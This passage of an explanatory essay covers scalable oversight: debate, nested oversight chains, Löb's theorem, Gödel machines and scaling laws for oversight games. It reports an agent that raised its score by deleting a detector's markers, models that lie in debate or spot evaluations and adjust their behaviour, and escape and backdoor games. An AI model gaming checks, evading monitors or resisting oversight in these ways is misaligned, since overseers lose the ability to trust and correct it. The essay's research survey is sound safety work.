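Training might also cycle between honesty and lying. Irving and colleagues describe how both debaters could learn to be honest, then forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, until one starts lying again and wins. Keeping older versions as opponents may help, but isn't guaranteed to work. Experiments that assign one debater to defend the truth and the other a falsehood can't reveal either problem, because the debaters can't choose whether to oppose each other.

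### The state of the proposals in 2026

Irving says the companies building the most capable models plan to use AI to supervise AI, along with training for good character and close monitoring. He thinks this could work, but says no method in use definitely works at scale. Researchers can't yet prove that one would work even in a simplified mathematical model of a superhuman system, which he pictures as a large collection of powerful rules of thumb. His own theorem about prover-estimator debate doesn't contradict this, because it assumes stable arguments and a trustworthy final judgement. He told 80,000 Hours there is still no good solution to obfuscated arguments.

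Companies have published little about using these protocols. Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a leading AI company using one in production. Irving believes developers have for some time trained models on their own critiques, a simpler method than any of the three proposals. This training doesn't protect against mistakes that both the model and its critic miss.

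## Passing trust from one generation to the next

An overseer might be able to supervise a system far beyond its own ability by working up to it in stages. In *nested oversight*, an overseer, such as a person, checks a slightly stronger model and, once satisfied, has that model check the next one, and so on. Leike and colleagues proposed a series of agents of this kind, and Burns and colleagues found that a chain of intermediate teachers worked better on chess puzzles than having the weakest model teach the strongest directly.

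No overseer in such a chain has to judge anything much more capable than itself. But if one overseer wrongly approves its successor, every later approval comes from a system that nobody should have trusted. Some researchers have therefore asked whether an agent could prove that its successor is safe. Others have tried to estimate how often a step would fail.

### Trusting what you can't predict

Anyone who could predict every move of a chess program, as fast as the program finds them, could play as well as the program by making those moves. For the same reason, an agent that designs a smarter successor can't know in advance everything the successor will do. It needs some general reason to trust the successor, just as a patient can trust a surgeon because of their training without predicting each cut.

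Fallenstein and Soares (2015) call this kind of reasoning *Vingean reflection*, after Vernor Vinge, a novelist who wrote about how hard it is to portray characters more intelligent than their author. They consider agents that act only when they can prove the action is acceptable. Suppose agent A follows this rule and wants to build agent B, which follows the same rule and uses the same logic but finds proofs much faster. A doesn't know which proofs B will find, but it knows that B will never act without one. To trust B, then, A seems to need only the further assumption that whatever this logic proves is true.

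Martin Löb's 1955 theorem prevents A from proving this, even though A already relies on the logic for its own decisions.

### Löb's theorem

Let T be a logic that includes basic arithmetic, and write □P for "T has a proof of P". Löb's theorem is:

if T proves (□P → P), then T proves P

The arrow means "if … then". So T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only when it can already prove P. A logic that could prove this about itself for every statement would also prove every statement, including that 0 = 1.

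The proof uses a sentence S that refers to its own provability. S is equivalent to "if T has a proof of S, then P", or □S → P. Arithmetic is rich enough to construct such a sentence. Now assume that T proves □P → P:

1. If T proves S, it can also check that proof, so it proves □S. Together, S and □S give P, so T proves P as well.
2. T can carry out the reasoning in step 1 itself, so it proves □S → □P.
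3. Combining this with the assumption, T proves □S → P.
4. But □S → P is equivalent to S, so T has just proved S.
5. By step 1, T therefore proves P.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case where P is the statement 0 = 1. □P → P then means that T is consistent, and T can prove this only if T is inconsistent.

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) applied Löb's theorem to agents that build other agents. Suppose agent A is building agent B. To approve B in advance, A has to prove, for each action B might take, that if B finds a proof that the action is safe, then it is safe. By Löb's theorem, A could then prove that each of those actions is safe, whether or not B finds a proof. Some of them presumably aren't safe, so if A's logic is trustworthy, A can't approve a successor that uses the same logic in the same way.

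The obstacle applies only to proofs that A hasn't seen. If B presents a finished proof, A can check it line by line and accept the conclusion, as the Lean kernel does with proofs from much stronger mathematicians. Someone who checks every proof before B acts doesn't need to trust B's reasoning in general, but gives up much of the benefit of a successor that works quickly and unattended.

### Partial remedies

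A could use a stronger logic than B. If B uses a logic T, and A uses T plus the axiom that everything T proves is true, A can approve B. But B can approve only agents with a logic weaker than T, so each generation must use a weaker logic than the last. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe ways to continue the chain of approvals indefinitely, but these either weaken what each agent proves about the next or rely on artificial assumptions.

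Complete trust in one's successors would also cause problems. Suppose an agent must ensure that somebody eventually presses a button, and can press it today or leave it to tomorrow's version of itself. If it can prove that tomorrow's version will ensure this, it has no need to press the button today. Tomorrow's version reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses it. Researchers call this the *procrastination paradox*.

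Another remedy is to settle for high probability instead of proof. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes more. It treats each probability as the price of a ticket that pays one dollar if the statement is true. The algorithm sets prices so that no trader whose strategy can be computed reasonably quickly can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount of money.

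Such an algorithm comes to trust its own reasoning. It becomes nearly certain that its logic has no contradictions up to a given length, which can be any length it can compute, however large. It also learns to trust its later probabilities. When it supposes that it will later give a statement a probability above 70%, it gives the statement a probability of about 70% or more now. Löb's theorem doesn't forbid this, because the algorithm is never completely certain.

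These guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that is, and the algorithm is far too slow for practical use. They also cover only the algorithm's trust in its own later beliefs, while an overseer needs to trust the actions of a different system. A logical inductor could correctly expect a successor to make excellent predictions, and the successor could still use those predictions to do harm.

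Löb's theorem probably isn't the main obstacle to overseeing the AI systems that companies build. A chain of ten generations would need only ten extra axioms of the kind described above, and few mathematicians would worry about them. It would be much harder to define "safe" exactly, or to prove anything so general about a neural network with billions of parameters. The theorem still shows that an agent can't establish its own trustworthiness just by reasoning more carefully, and that a successor with the same logic would have the same problem.

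### Gödel machines, with and without proofs

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a program that would improve itself only on the strength of proofs. His *Gödel machine* starts with some ordinary method of solving problems and a second component that searches for proofs about the machine's own code. It can rewrite any part of itself, including the component that searches for proofs, once it proves that:

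expected utility of making this rewrite now > expected utility of continuing to search

Utility is whatever score the designer has told the machine to maximise. If the machine keeps searching, it can still make any rewrite it finds later, so a proof that a rewrite has higher utility than continuing to search also shows that waiting for something better isn't worthwhile. Schmidhuber concluded that every rewrite the machine makes is the best choice available, given its axioms.

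But useful changes to complicated programs rarely come with such proofs. Nobody has proved that TD-Gammon's neural network plays better backgammon than a random player, although a few games make it obvious. A Gödel machine that played at random would have to ignore that network if it found it. Löb's theorem would also be an obstacle if the machine tried to approve a new version of itself that would make further rewrites using the same logic.

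The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) relies on tests instead of proofs. It starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and the software around it. A model examines a task the agent failed and suggests an improvement, which the agent makes by editing its own software. The system then tests the new version on programming tasks. If the new version still works, it joins an archive from which the system picks the parents of later versions. Weaker versions stay in the archive too, because some of them have better descendants than the current best version does.

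After 80 rounds, the best agent could fix 50% of the real software bugs in a standard test, up from 20% at the start. On a second test, with problems in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The language model stayed the same, so the gains came from better tools and working methods, such as making several attempts at a bug and choosing among them.

Tests let the system keep improvements that no one could have proved to be improvements, but also changes that only look like improvements. In a separate experiment, the developers rewarded agents for not inventing the results of tools they hadn't run. One agent raised its score by removing the markers that the developers' detector relied on. Requiring a proof wouldn't necessarily have prevented this. If the designer had defined utility as the detector's score, a Gödel machine could have proved that removing the markers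 would increase utility.

### The arithmetic of a chain

Without proofs, each step in a chain has some chance of failing. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure that chance by treating oversight as a game between an overseer and a system that tries to get past it. They had language models play both roles against one another, and gave each model one Elo rating as an overseer and another as an opponent. An overseer rated G beats an opponent rated H with probability

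p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Two equally rated players each win half the time. A 400-point lead makes the odds ten to one, so the stronger player wins 91% of games.

They then compared these ratings with each model's general ability. They expected models below some level of ability to play a game very badly, ratings to rise steadily with ability above that level, and the rise to stop once play was perfect. A simple counting game fit this pattern. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who reaches 1, 6, 11 or 16 can always win from there, so extra intelligence doesn't help a model that has worked this out. An overseer could keep up with an arbitrarily capable system on a task like that.

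The four games meant to resemble oversight had no such ceiling within the range tested. In Mafia, a party game, five players try to identify one hidden opponent. In Debate, a judge chooses between two debaters. In Backdoor Code, a reviewer looks for a flaw that another model deliberately put in a program. In Wargames, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, a second plays the company's monitor, and a third decides what happens.

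More capable models were better overseers in Mafia, Wargames and most versions of Debate. Capability made little difference to how well the debaters or the AI trying to escape performed. In Backdoor Code, capability helped the opponent much more than the reviewer, but mainly because weaker models often failed to produce a working flaw. The reviewer was no more likely to miss a working flaw if a stronger model had written it.

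For a chain of *n* steps, every overseer has to win:

chance of success = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Engels and colleagues used this formula to estimate the chance of safely reaching a system 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, using the best number of steps for each game. The chance was 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. Even the Debate figure is barely above the 50% a judge would score by tossing a coin. For comparison, they cite an American safety goal for nuclear reactors of less than one core accident in 10,000 years of operation.

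The formula is easier to understand in a simple case. Suppose that each extra point of general ability adds one point to a model's rating in both roles. Let D be the total gap in ability that the chain has to cover, and let A be the overseer's advantage, the number of points by which it outrates an opponent of equal general ability. With *n* equal steps,

chance of success = 1 / (1 + 10^((D/n − A)/400))ⁿ

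For a gap of 400 points, this gives:

| Steps | No advantage at equal ability | 400-point advantage at equal ability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 6% | 58% |
| 4 | 2% | 52% |
| 10 | 0.03% | 31% |

Engels and colleagues proved that a single step is always best when the overseer has no advantage. However small the steps are, each overseer faces an opponent at least as good as itself and wins at most half the time, so two steps succeed at most a quarter of the time.

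With a 400-point advantage, a second step helps because it raises the chance of winning each game from 50% to 76%, which makes the chance of winning both 58%. Each further step adds another game to win but raises the chance of winning each game by less, since that chance can't exceed 91%. When the overseer's advantage is very large, the best number of steps approaches the gap divided by 174 points.

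Splitting up a larger gap can make a bigger difference. With a 400-point advantage, covering a 1,200-point gap would succeed 1% of the time in one step and 19% of the time in six, the best number of steps. With an 800-point advantage, the best chain would succeed 83% of the time. Increasing the advantage therefore helps more than dividing the gap more finely. Engels and colleagues recommend looking for forms of oversight in which the overseer starts ahead and gains more from extra ability than its opponent does.

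Even a small risk of losing control at each generation accumulates over many generations. If each new generation brings a 1% chance of permanently losing control, the chance of still having control falls to half after 69 generations. At 5%, it takes only 14. To prevent this decline, the overseers' advantage would have to keep growing.

### What the calculation leaves out

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that failures at different steps are independent. In the two-step chain, each overseer wins 76% of the time, so the formula gives a 58% chance that both succeed. The true figure could be as high as 76% if both fail in exactly the same circumstances, or as low as 52% if their failures never coincide. Successive models from one company probably share many weaknesses, which would make the formula too pessimistic about the chance that the whole chain holds. Shared weaknesses would also make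 failures harder to discover, because a later overseer would tend to miss what an earlier one had missed. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only single steps, and that dependence between steps could make errors either grow or shrink.

The games also assume that the system always tries to get past its overseer. If only one model in ten would try, the same two-step chain would avoid disaster 95% of the time. Nobody knows the actual proportion, and it may change as models become more capable.

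However, winning a game means only that the overseer noticed something wrong. The developers still have to fix the model and submit it again. Suppose their methods always produced a bad model, and the overseer had a 76% chance of catching each one. If they kept retraining, a bad model would get through after about four attempts on average. Developers would need to understand what went wrong, because retraining until a model passes selects for models that the overseer can't catch.

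The figures for a 400-point gap also extrapolate the fitted lines well beyond the data. The 14 models in the study spanned only 274 points, from 1,103 to 1,377, on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous replies and vote for the better one. All the models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones are far more capable.

Chat ratings are a questionable measure of ability. A 400-point lead means that people would prefer one model's replies about ten times out of eleven, but they might prefer them for style. Engels and colleagues suspect that preferences like this explain some odd results among the weaker models. A worse problem arises at the top of the scale, where the ratings depend on judges who are weaker than the models. If voters can't tell which of two expert answers is better, their votes will put the two models close together even if one is far more capable.

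Whether people expect a chain of oversight to get harder to maintain depends partly on how they measure progress. In the comments on *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a 2025 post by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, one side argued that AI ability grows exponentially, so each new model is further ahead of the last and harder for it to oversee. A sceptic asked what units this was in, since an exponential curve becomes a straight line on a log scale. Another participant suggested measuring the gap by how often a new model's answers beat its predecessor's, and thought that chat ratings had risen at a fairly steady rate. Neither measure directly shows how often an overseer would miss a serious problem in its successor's work, which is the information needed to judge whether oversight will hold.

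### Garbage in, garbage out

Many researchers hope that AI systems will do most of the work of making their successors safe. Yudkowsky objects that people can't reliably tell good arguments about AI safety from bad ones, so they can't train an AI to produce good ones. He imagines a charitable foundation that holds essay contests to find out what it is getting wrong about the risks of AI. The judges always give the prize to someone who assures them that the risk is even smaller than they thought. An AI trained on such verdicts would learn to be reassuring.

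This is too strong as a general rule, since students can outperform weak teachers whose mistakes are random. But the judges in Yudkowsky's example make the same mistake every time. Hubinger makes the related point that people can correct a system weaker than themselves by reading what it did and finding the problem, but with any smarter system they have "no way of obtaining ground truth".

One reply is that the AI would learn most of its abilities from tasks with checkable answers, not from such verdicts. Human judgement would come in only at the end, to shape how it handles questions that nobody can check. People would then reward it for changing its mind in response to evidence as sensibly as the most reasonable people do, rather than for sharing their current opinions. If it does this, it could work for the equivalent of many years and reach conclusions about as good as people would reach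 with that much time. Defenders of this plan add conditions, including that the AI isn't secretly working against its developers and that it keeps its good qualities as it works.

This lets overseers judge the reasoning behind a conclusion, which is often easier than judging the conclusion itself. A teacher, for example, can recognise careful reasoning in an essay on an unfamiliar subject. But critics say that an AI's success on tasks people can check is weak evidence of how it will do on tasks they can't, and that the people deciding whether the AI reasons sensibly are the same people whose judgement was in doubt. The conditions also assume much of what an overseer would want to find out.

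Critics and defenders also disagree about how the long period of work would happen. One defender suggested that many copies of an AI that can imitate a person for three months would together produce what that person could do in six. Critics object that some work can't be divided among copies because each step depends on the last, and that a successor knows only what its predecessor managed to write down. They also argue that a combination of safe parts isn't always safe. The defender replied that the suggestion was only an illustration, and that AI systems would probably find better methods before long.

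Another reply is that each generation has to align only a slightly more capable successor, and more capable models can put much more work into oversight, so the task needn't become harder as abilities grow. The arithmetic above supports only part of this. Small steps don't help unless the overseer has an advantage over a system of equal ability, but extra work might provide one. For example, a thousand copies of a trusted model could examine a single decision by its successor from every angle they can think of. This would help much less if the copies all shared a blind spot, or if the successor's reasoning contained a flaw that none of them could find.

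Some people at AI companies compare the plan to hiring. Managers regularly employ people more competent than themselves, and they accept some risk that an employee will be disruptive or will do work that only looks good to a manager who can't evaluate it. The comparison is partly fair, but an employer can usually ask for references, compare the employee with others in the same profession, and wait to see how the work turns out. A company that introduces a new kind of AI every few months is less able to do these things.

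### Which models come first

Any such plan needs models that can work out how to control a superhuman system before that system exists, so these models will be weaker than the system. They also have to be trustworthy enough to use and capable enough to make real progress on the problem. If models become dangerous before they become good at this research, no generation will be suitable to take on the work. Models' poor scores on *TASTE*, which tests how well they judge research proposals, are a bad sign.

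Experience with weaker models may also be a poor guide to stronger ones. According to the summary of his interview with Reed, Irving expects a "phase shift" as models pass human intelligence. People can usually find some way to check a model's work until then, but this becomes less and less possible afterwards. His new research organisation, Resolution, plans to study this shift in advance, using mathematical models and small experiments designed to reproduce the problems that appear above human level.

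Irving is still much more hopeful than Yudkowsky. When the two debated scalable oversight at a conference in August 2026 (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*), Yudkowsky said he expected the alignment of superhuman AI to be "beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors". Irving raised his hand high to signal strong disagreement.

Christiano, who is now on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, assessed current approaches in a November 2026 interview with Patel, *Paul Christiano* (2026). According to Patel's summary, he thinks that better graders and fixes for reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing what its developers wanted, will help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. The hope is that AI systems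 will find the solution themselves while AI research is speeding up, which is the handover Yudkowsky objects to.

Christiano also thinks there may be little time. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers don't slow down, and the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than 1%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, remarks that Christiano might have described much the same situation in 2016, apart from the timing.

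In a lecture in Toronto that month, Christiano said that AI systems can notice when someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). This problem affects every generation, because a more capable overseer could try to write more convincing tests, but its successor would also be better at recognising them.

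Christiano wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research from theft. He worries that if a company built a very powerful system and held it back for safety reasons, someone might steal it or the methods for building it. The company might then feel unable to stop, even if an overseer had correctly reported that the next model wasn't safe.
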